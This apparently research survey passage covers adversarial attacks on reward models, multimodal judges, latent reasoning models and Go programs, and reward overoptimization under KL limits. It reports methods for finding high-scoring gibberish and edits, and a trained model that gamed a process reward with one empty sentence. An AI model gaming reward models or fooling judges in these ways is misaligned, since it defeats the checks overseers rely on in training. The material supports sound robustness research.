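Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a flaw in the 99% criterion, which checks each token while feeding the model the correct preceding text. When the model continues from its own output, one early wrong token can make everything after it wrong, and the remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the target one token at a time and accepted no errors. They still recovered an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector with Llama 3.1 8B.

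Tarasov and colleagues also put such a vector in front of ordinary tasks. The model did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely when it had to write its answers, even with the original text in its context. They conclude that the vector steers the model by brute force and doesn't store the text in a form the model can use. That makes it less useful for compression, but an attack only requires the steering. Suitable vectors also seem to be plentiful, since equally good ones lay far apart and pointed in nearly unrelated directions, even when the optimisation had started from the same place.

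### What the count means for a value model

Fort's attacker had to control a whole passage of output. Someone attacking a value model has far less to control, because the model returns only a single number or a verdict such as "good" or "bad". Neither Fort nor Carlini and colleagues did the short calculation that follows.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token carries about 15.6 bits, so the writer of a 100-token answer controls about 1,560 bits. If fixing one output bit takes 8.3 bits of control, as in Fort's token attack, then an attacker could fix a one-bit good-or-bad verdict with about half a token. The full answer has about 190 times as many bits as that requires. Fixing a score with 16 bits of precision would take about 133 bits, or about 9 tokens.

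Restricting the attacker doesn't change the picture much:

- An attacker who may only swap synonyms in a 20-word text, with ten substitutes per word, has 6.7 × 10²⁰ versions to choose from. That is 69 bits, still eight times what the verdict requires.
- An attacker who must write like a book has perhaps 3 bits per token, judging by the figures of Kuratov and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B. A hundred tokens then come to about 300 bits.
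- An attacker who may move each of a photograph's 150,528 values by up to 8 steps has 17 choices for each, or about 615,000 bits in all.

A photograph therefore gives an attacker about 400 times as much room as a 100-token answer, but the answer already gives more than enough to attack a value model. By this count, the limited room in text protects a language model from an attacker who wants to make it output a long chosen passage, but hardly protects a value model.

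The extrapolation is loose, though. The figure of 8.3 comes from one model with 70 million parameters, using random targets in random contexts and a greedy search. Fort's shortest target was a whole token, and the rule may not hold for a single bit. In his data, the first output token required the most input tokens, about 12 compared with an average of 8. A reward model also learns from comparisons between answers, and nobody has measured whether its resistance to attack resembles that of the language model it was built from.

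A more basic problem is that an attacker can control an output without being able to make it wrong. For example, whoever picks the last digit of a number fully controls the output of a program that reports whether the number is odd or even, yet the program never errs. Similarly, changing one token, from "prescribed" to "forbade", should change a value model's verdict. The bit count shows that the attacker has room to search, but not whether the search will find a bad answer with a high score. That depends on whether the model makes such mistakes.

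In Fort's experiments, every successful attack is also an error by the model, because a particular string of random tokens is never a reasonable continuation of a random text. With value models, researchers have to search for errors, and searches restricted to tokens have found large ones in current models. For example, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used meaningless text to get average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 from a leading reward model, while good reference answers averaged 17.5.

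### A value model attacked both ways

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on value models. It studied process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution instead of only its final answer. The attacker started from eight flawed solutions to competition problems and tried to raise their scores, which range from 0 to 1.

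For Skywork-1.5B, adding a single freely adjustable vector to the end of each solution raised the average score substantially. Adding a single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. With 50 tokens it reached 0.576, and with 100 it reached 0.954. The same 100 tokens also raised the average score of eight solutions not used in the search from 0.305 to 0.924. Fort's ratio would suggest this pattern, in which one vector has the effect of many tokens. But 100 tokens is far more than the half token in the calculation above, perhaps because one string had to work for eight solutions at once and push the score nearly to its maximum.

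Token search did much worse on two larger models. On Skywork-7B, it raised the score from 0.287 to at most 0.352. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, solutions scored 0.658 without added tokens and at most 0.437 with them. Tiwari and colleagues describe this model as resisting optimisation entirely, and suggest that the reason is its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step.

Then they trained a small language model with reinforcement learning on the same Qwen reward. Within 100 training steps, its score reached 1.0, while the share of problems it solved fell to zero. It learned to reply to every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply scored well because the reward model penalizes wrong steps, and a sentence without mathematics contains none.

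Here too, the failed token search was weak evidence about whether high-scoring bad answers existed, but for a different reason than with GPT-2. The token search had to keep the flawed solution and could only add to it, while the language model could leave it out. No token search could have found the empty sentence under that restriction.

### Where text models take continuous inputs

Most users of a language model can only send it tokens, but continuous data can enter in several ways, most commonly as images. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort warns about images and retrieval systems, and Carlini and colleagues expected audio to open another route. Like an image, an audio recording consists of many finely graded numbers.

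Developers already use language models with image input as value models, to judge how well a generated picture matches its description or whether it is safe to show. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked such judges by changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Their attack uses 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the judge more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows each thing in the description, and to move the judge's internal state toward the states that high-scoring pictures produce.

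They tested 750 generated pictures with several scoring methods, all on a scale up to 100. With one method, the attack raised the average score from a LLaVA-based judge from 63.0 to 98.6. With another, it raised the average from a judge based on the newer Qwen2.5-VL from 81.0 to 94.0. Random noise moved these two averages by less than one point, as expected, because many small changes add up to a large effect only when they are aligned. One scoring method was harder to inflate, and with it the LLaVA-based judge's score rose only from 89.2 to 89.9.

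These judges fail like image classifiers, even though a language model produces the score. The weakness also matters beyond deliberate attacks. If a developer trains an image generator on such a judge's score, the optimizer can make the same fine adjustments to the output pixels as an attacker.

Some newer systems convert pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before passing them to the language model. The attacker still controls the pixels, so this conversion may not restore the protection of discrete input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) examines converters that turn each picture into 128 tokens. Changes of 2 or 4 steps per pixel value replaced the large majority of the tokens, even when the attack failed to fool the system as a whole. Training the converters on attacked pictures made the tokens much more stable. The protection seems to depend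 on whether the attacker's own choices are discrete, and converting the picture to tokens afterward doesn't change those choices.

Many retrieval systems paste documents into the prompt as text, which limits an attacker to tokens. But some store each document as vectors and feed these directly into the model. Fort points out that whoever controls the retrieval then controls the embeddings. Someone who can only write a document for the database has much less power, because the system's own encoder turns the words into vectors.

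Attacks on embeddings transfer between models less well than attacks on tokens. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers optimised 80 vectors to make one language model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with embeddings of the same size. The vectors failed on those models, whereas token strings often transfer. This makes sense, because models' vocabularies have much more in common than their internal representations. An attacker using continuous vectors therefore needs access to the target model or an exact copy.

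An ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as text, while a latent reasoning model passes itself a few continuous vectors, often around ten, before answering. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether this makes a model easier to mislead when the attacker can still only enter tokens. They used GCG to find five tokens that would lead to a wrong answer when placed before a school mathematics problem.

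The latent reasoning model CODI fell from 56.0% correct to 3.9% under attack. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI is built on, writes out its reasoning and fell only from 40.7% to 25.3%. Four other latent models dropped to between 0.2% and 4.2%. Numbers appeared in 70% of the attack strings for CODI, compared with under 1% of those for Llama.

To test whether the vectors caused the drop in accuracy, Chen, Li and colleagues swapped them between attacked and unattacked runs of the same problem. CODI's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 33.0% when it was given the unaltered problem with vectors from an attacked run, and rose from 2.7% to 25.7% when it was given the attacked problem with clean vectors. So the vectors account for only part of the drop. In another latent model, RoT, swapping in the attacked vectors made almost no difference.

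These models are small and were tested on short mathematics problems, and training them for latent reasoning changed more than the form of their intermediate steps. The researchers suggest that writing out a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to notice and correct an early mistake, which would help even if tokens themselves offered no protection. Still, the result shows that a model with token input can be very fragile when it compresses its computation into a few vectors. A value model that reasoned this way before giving its score might be fragile too, but the researchers did not test one.

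## What attacks on text reward models and Go programs have found

Several groups have searched current reward models for bad answers with high scores and found many. The bit count alone can't show whether such answers exist. It is sometimes hard to judge how bad these answers are, because editing an answer can change its meaning. Programs that play the board game Go provide a cleaner test, because their inputs are also discrete and the rules determine who has won.

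### Rejected answers that outscore chosen ones

Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two public preference datasets. They attacked it on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Each prompt comes with one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and they kept only prompts for which the model scored the chosen answer highest. They then edited each rejected answer until it outscored the chosen one or the search reached 512 steps. At each step, they tried 16 new edits on each of the 16 best versions so far, or 256 candidates.

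The edits came from three sources:

- Crude edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens according to HotFlip's estimate, which requires access to the model's internals.
- Language-model swaps replace words with suggestions from a masked language model.

| Kind of edit | Success rate | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, successful runs |
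|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 97.9 | about 68 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 93.8 | about 73 |
| Language-model swaps | 99.3% | 48.6 | about 45 |

The averages for all runs count each failure as 512 steps. Of the 300 attacks with crude edits, for example, 20 failed, and those failures contribute 34 of the 97.9 steps. The last column removes them. (A table caption in the paper describes the published averages as covering successful attacks only, but the description of the method has failed runs logged as 512.)

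An attacker without the gradient did about as well as one with it. Discrete input makes the gradient harder to use, but with this search budget the attacker hardly needed it. Even the slowest attacks, which were guided by the gradient, averaged only about five minutes each on one high-end graphics processor.

In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence from the web or Wikipedia into each chosen answer, trying 200 different sentences per answer. Only 2.3% of the insertions raised the score at all. By contrast, a single language-model swap often raised a rejected answer's score, even without a search. They note, though, that many of these swaps may fit the context, so a small rise isn't necessarily an error.

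Tamber and colleagues also attacked a retrieval model, which finds passages relevant to a query, after training it to resist crude edits. Enlarging the search from a maximum of 8,192 candidates to 131,072 raised the attack's success rate from 9.3% to 78.0%.

Better reward models weren't reliably harder to fool. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Crude edits succeeded on 86.0% of rejected answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% for the 3-billion model, and 84.0% for the 8-billion model. Language-model swaps succeeded at least 89% of the time against all three.

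### Whether an edited answer is still a bad one

These success rates assume that a rejected answer stays worse than the chosen one however much the attacker edits it. Tamber and colleagues did not ask people to check this. In a 200-word answer, 45 word swaps would change more than a fifth of the words, and some of those swaps could improve it. For example, if an answer names Sydney as the capital of Australia, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" corrects it, and the score should rise. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, language-model swaps often changed how people labelled a text, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

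In one published example, the edits changed the meaning of the answer considerably. The prompt asks for instructions for building a program that generates racial slurs. The chosen answer refuses, while the rejected one explains how to do it in eight steps. The attacker could edit only the text from step 6 onward. After 195 language-model swaps, step 6 aims to make the program "almost useless", and the ending warns that racist content is illegal. The edited text is closer to a refusal than the original was, so some increase in score is reasonable. But steps 1 to 5 still explain how to build the program, so the reward model was wrong to score the edited text above a plain refusal.

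Crude edits, such as scrambled letters and repeated words, are better evidence of error than language-model swaps. They succeeded 93.3% of the time and rarely improve an answer, except perhaps by making harmful instructions harder to follow. The swaps succeeded 99.3% of the time, but they probably made some answers better. Such a success would be a false alarm only if the edited answer had become as good as the chosen one, which seems unlikely to happen often. So a search can find many errors in the reward model, though the exact share is uncertain.

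### Training on the attacks

Tamber and colleagues then tried to remove the errors by training on edited answers. During training, software makes one edit to an answer and compares the two scores. If the edited version scores higher, the training objective adds a penalty:

penalty = w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

Here r is the reward model's score, and the weight w sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 3 and the edited version 5, the penalty is 4w. If the edited version scores 2, there is no penalty.

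They used this penalty with crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. They also tested two other methods. One shifts the embeddings slightly along the gradient and trains on the result, much as Mądry and colleagues did with images. The other trains the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded at medium training strength.

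| Trained on | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
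| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Most training methods helped mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Training on shifted embeddings, the text version of the main defence for images, lowered the success of the three edit attacks by only one to four percentage points, apparently because a small shift around an existing answer has little in common with a chain of 50 or 100 token swaps. At two other strengths, this training raised the success of inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4%. Training a reranker (a model that sorts search results) on inserted sentences also made gradient-guided swaps slightly easier, reducing the average number of steps from 62 to 52.

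The success rates understate the gains because the search was so large that it often succeeded eventually. The combined training nearly tripled the average number of steps for crude edits and for gradient-guided swaps, to 276 and 272. For language-model swaps, the average rose from 48.6 to 83.1. Stronger training, with the highest weight on gradient-guided swaps, lowered success rates to 30.3% for crude edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for language-model swaps. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.8%.

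The hardened reward models also produced somewhat better chatbots. Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with ones given the combined training, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. Chatbots trained with a hardened reward model won about 46% of the comparisons, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. They also drifted less from the starting model. The advantage is small, and it depends on the judgment of another learned model.

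Chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model also improved, beating the original Llama in 53% to 56% of comparisons and losing about 40%. So a reward model can be easy to attack and still improve a chatbot, at least in a short training run with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Gibberish found from scores alone

In their 2026 study of reward models, Zhang and colleagues searched for text that was clearly not an answer, so they didn't have to judge whether an edited answer was still bad. One of their targets was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Tamber and colleagues also attacked this model.

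The attacker is a second language model, which writes an ordinary answer to a prompt. A fixed rule then replaces each token with another, which turns the answer into gibberish. In one version, the rule is a random permutation of the vocabulary. In the other, the attacker and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the software looks up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary. The reward model scores the gibberish as a reply to the prompt, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to write token sequences whose scrambled versions score well.

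Scrambling matters because a language model normally produces readable text, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. With scrambling, the search starts with nonsense text. The attacker received only scores, eight for each of 64 prompts before every update. Zhang and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The baselines were strings of 2,048 random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. The percentages are the share of outputs that outscored GPT-5's answer, with eight outputs per prompt for each attack.

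| Text | Llama-based model, average score | Outscored GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, average score | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, wrong vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's reply repeats programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The permuted gibberish led GPT-5 by about 26 points on average, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to odds of roughly 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

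Random tokens scored badly, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't get a high score. On the Llama-based model, none of the 800 random strings beat GPT-5, which puts the true share that would below about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). That share need not be astronomically small. On the Qwen-based model, one random string in a hundred beat GPT-5. Even a minute share would leave the attacker with a huge number of targets, because there are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 tokens.

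The search could find high-scoring outputs because the scores distinguished bad failures from less bad ones. Before training, the permuted text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and about 1% of the outputs scored higher than GPT-5's. The attacker could make progress even without those few successes, by reinforcing an output that scored −10 when the others scored −18. Training raised the average past GPT-5's and finally to 43.78, while the permutation rule stayed the same.

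The high score can depend on the whole string. Zhang and colleagues cut off the wrong-vocabulary gibberish at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each resulting beginning with the Llama-based model. The shortest beginnings scored below zero, and the average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. A search that built up the text from left to right and kept the highest-scoring beginnings would probably have missed these strings. Reinforcement learning scored only finished texts, so low-scoring beginnings didn't matter. A length limit of 1,792 tokens would stop these strings, but an attacker could train under that limit.

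Against the same Llama-based model, Tamber and colleagues' edits succeeded 84% to 94% of the time. The two tests use different prompts and standards, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to beat answers from a strong chatbot, often by a wide margin, and succeeded every time with one of its rules. It succeeded partly because it had no existing answer to preserve.

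### Failures that people can read

A developer could filter out gibberish before scoring it, but some failures are readable text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) also trained a language model to attack reward models, but theirs writes in natural language. Readable text with a high score may be good, so they reward the attacker for answers that the target model scores high and other reward models score low, treating the disagreement as a sign of error.

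This attack found low-quality answers that even Nemotron 340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, scored highly. Adding those answers to the training data made later reinforcement learning more stable and improved its results, but took about three times the usual computation. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any bad answer that all the reward models overrate. These shared errors may well be common, because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Tamber and colleagues add that this work did not test whether the retrained models resist standard attacks such as word swaps.

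Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, keep the text bad in a different way. They start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. At each position, the search considers only the tokens this model rates as most likely and picks the one with the largest value of

r(text so far) + α · log p(token),

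where r is the reward model's score, p is the language model's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. The result should be a readable bad answer with a high score. Running the search the other way, with a normal language model and the lowest scores, gives good answers that the reward model underrates.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 were used to check that the answers still belonged to the intended class. The guided search was better than simpler methods at finding underrated good answers. For overrated bad answers, which an optimizer can exploit, random changes and prompted rewrites worked about as well. So readable overestimates in these reward models could be found without a search aimed at the models' weaknesses. The reward models were also fairly weak before any attack, with 63% and 69% accuracy on ordinary test pairs from two datasets.

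Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the models after adding about 10% more data made from the failures. On average, the retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words better, but not capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by one or two percentage points.

Some readable attacks are only a word or a character long. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding the word "Solution" or a colon can make a language model judge give a high score regardless of the answer's quality. This fits the estimate that controlling a good-or-bad verdict takes less than one token. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses subtler errors by training a step-checking model against an opponent that learns to write convincing but wrong reasoning steps.

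### Go positions with meaningless stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, so the input to a Go program is as discrete as text. Unlike words, though, stones have no synonyms, and the rules of Go determine the winner without human raters.

Go programs such as KataGo, the strongest one publicly available, use a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. That estimate makes the network a value model. KataGo looks ahead by scoring likely continuations with the same network, and it plays better the more positions it examines.

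Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for a Go equivalent of the tiny pixel change. They added one or two stones that make no difference to the game, usually inside territory that one side already controls. To check this, they ran KataGo with a long look-ahead and required that its estimate of the chance of winning change by at most 10 percentage points. They then tested the networks of four Go programs, without look-ahead, on the altered positions.

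The table gives the share of recorded games in which the search found a failure of KataGo's network in at least one of the game's roughly 300 positions.

| Error | One added stone | One or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning off by at least 50 points | 99% | 100% |
| Estimated chance of winning off by at least 70 points | 86% | 94% |
| Chosen move costs at least 50 points | 70% | 92% |
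| Chosen move costs at least 70 points | 55% | 82% |

These failures weren't especially rare. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and the search tested them one after another, without using earlier results to look for larger errors. It still needed only about 6,000 evaluations of KataGo's network, on average, to find an error of 50 points in the estimate. KataGo's estimates were also easier to corrupt than those of Leela Zero, a program it beats more than 99% of the time.

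Looking ahead helped KataGo, but when it examined 50 continuations before each move, the attack still found a losing move in 68% of the 19 games tested. Three amateur players checked 100 of the failures and agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all of them, quickly in 90 cases and after more thought in the other 10. They could tell that the network's move was wrong every time it played without look-ahead, and 70% of the time it played with look-ahead.

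Lan and colleagues traced many of the bad moves to the network's reliance on where the last stone was played. In ordinary games the best reply is often nearby, so this location is a useful clue, like the fragile patterns in photographs. A meaningless stone makes the clue misleading. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its moves fell from 84% to 58% in one set of games.

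### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that Lan and colleagues' positions are unrealistic because an opponent can't normally add stones to the board out of turn. Their own attacker, which has to play by the rules, is a second Go program that learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

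The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under a scoring rule for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing KataGo had used. Lan and colleagues reply that people wouldn't normally score the game this way, so KataGo had won under realistic rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

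Repeating the attack on this protected version produced a new adversary that found a real weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or 2,223 days on a single graphics processor. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo needs far fewer positions than that to beat the best human players. Against the unprotected KataGo with 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. That much look-ahead takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

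The adversary loses to amateur Go players and beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. The same strategy works on other programs, though the trained adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help.

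Discrete moves, superhuman skill and look-ahead together didn't remove the Go program's failures, and an attacker could find them from the network's outputs. They did make the failures take far more computation to find. An image attack takes seconds, while the Go attack took the equivalent of six years on one processor, although the adversary can then win repeatedly with little extra computation.

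### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The retrained program won all 50 test games against the original adversary while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo, which was examining 4,096 positions per move.

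In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had by then more than doubled. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with a new adversary in each. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

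| Defence | Positions examined per move | Wins by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary with 91% used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary needed 6% of its target's training compute. All the others in the table used variants of the ring, and the one with 81% needed less than 5% of its target's training compute.

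The defences made attacks harder. When the program trained over nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the adversary that had won 81% of games won only 4%. Defending against any one known adversary also took relatively little computing. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But each defence left variants of the attack that a new adversary could find. These variants look almost the same to a person, and a novice can learn to avoid them all, but the network apparently had to learn each one separately.

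Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which KataGo learns from games against itself. An opponent that misjudges the ring in the same way never builds it on purpose, so KataGo gets little training in judging it correctly. A reward model is likewise trained on few human comparisons that involve strings of programming terms. KataGo's developer can reliably label every new attack from the result of the game, whereas someone has to read each new high-scoring text and decide whether it's any good.

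## How far ordinary training and sampling reach these failures

Zhang and colleagues used a search program to find gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answers. Chatbot developers instead ask a language model for several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they train the model to score higher. Both methods start from a model that writes ordinary text, so a failure matters to developers only if sampling or training can reach it from that text.

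### Distance in nats

Researchers usually measure how far an optimizer has moved by the KL divergence. If p₀ is the starting model and p the changed one, then

KL = average of ln( p(y) / p₀(y) ) over the texts y that p writes.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer with probability q, and the changed model gives only answers of that kind but otherwise writes the same way. The KL divergence of the changed model from the starting one is then ln(1/q). This is about 3 nats if the starting model gives such answers one time in 20, and 13.8 nats if it gives them one time in a million.

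The same reasoning works for best-of-N sampling. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. Since ln u averages −1/N,

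KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

By this formula, keeping the best of 16 answers moves the output by 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 by 5.9, and the best of a million by 12.8. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. For example, if a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers one draws, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N tries, as with long texts.

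The number of answers also limits which failures best-of-N can reach. A failure that occurs in a fraction q of ordinary answers appears at least once among N of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is one in 1,000, this probability is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000.

### Training with a penalty and without one

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β × KL, where the weight β is the price of one nat. The ideal result has a simple form. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives it as a ratio between any two outputs a and b:

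p(a) / p(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

With β at 0.1, a two-point lead in score multiplies a bad answer's odds relative to a good one by e^20. The bad answer can therefore start out 20 nats less likely and still end up equally common.

In theory, training with a KL penalty reaches much the same outputs as sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-N that draws a random number of answers, and proves that its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal penalised model's. The penalty also holds back useful learning, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

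Without a penalty, training can move the model far from its starting point, because each update uses answers from the model produced by the previous update. If a habit occurs in one answer in 1,000 and each update triples its frequency, it appears in every answer after seven updates. By then, a more extreme version that the starting model would never have written may be common enough for training to reinforce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, while doubling N in best-of-N sampling adds less than 0.7 nats.

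### When a limit on distance is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether keeping the KL divergence small protects against errors in the reward model. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0,

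which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

If scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, then a changed model can have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof gives a recipe. Choose a high threshold t and make scores above it occur with frequency c/t. Each such answer adds more than t to the total, so the average rises by about c or more. The cost in nats is roughly

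(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ).

If c = 10 and the tail shrinks like 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the changed model produces an extreme answer 1% of the time, compared with once in a billion for the starting model. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.16 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats and the gain is at least as large. If the tail shrinks like e^(−t) instead, the divergence is about 10 nats at both values of t.

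In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the answers stay the same, so the score rises sharply while the true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It can't happen with light-tailed scores, because a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true quality without limit.

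Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyzed best-of-N when quality does have a maximum. As N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer keeps rising toward the maximum if the errors are normally distributed. It levels off below the maximum if the tail of the errors shrinks exactly exponentially, and eventually falls back to the average quality of a random answer if the errors are heavy-tailed.

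These results assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst answers, the very highest scores go to bad answers, and best-of-N with a large N does worse than picking at random. Reward models may well have errors of this kind, since raters rarely compare really strange answers and the scores for those are the least certain.

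Kwa and colleagues also produced the heavy-tailed failure on purpose. They trained a model with a billion parameters on an ordinary reward plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training software automatically adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. The model first wrote sensible text that used "the" rather often, then text that contained little else, and its score passed a billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

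### What a high-scoring string costs

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They mainly tested Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with seven billion parameters. Its scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for them with a faster version of GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. After 1,000 steps, the search had found a 133-token string with a reward of 2.24, while the chatbot's own texts averaged 0.33. The string's log-probability under the chatbot was −1,339.7 nats.

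The string has a negative log-probability of 1339.7 nats, or about 10.1 nats per token. A token chosen uniformly at random from Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary has a negative log-probability of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, so the string is almost as unlikely as random text. Finding it by sampling would take about e^1339.7 tries, or 10^582.

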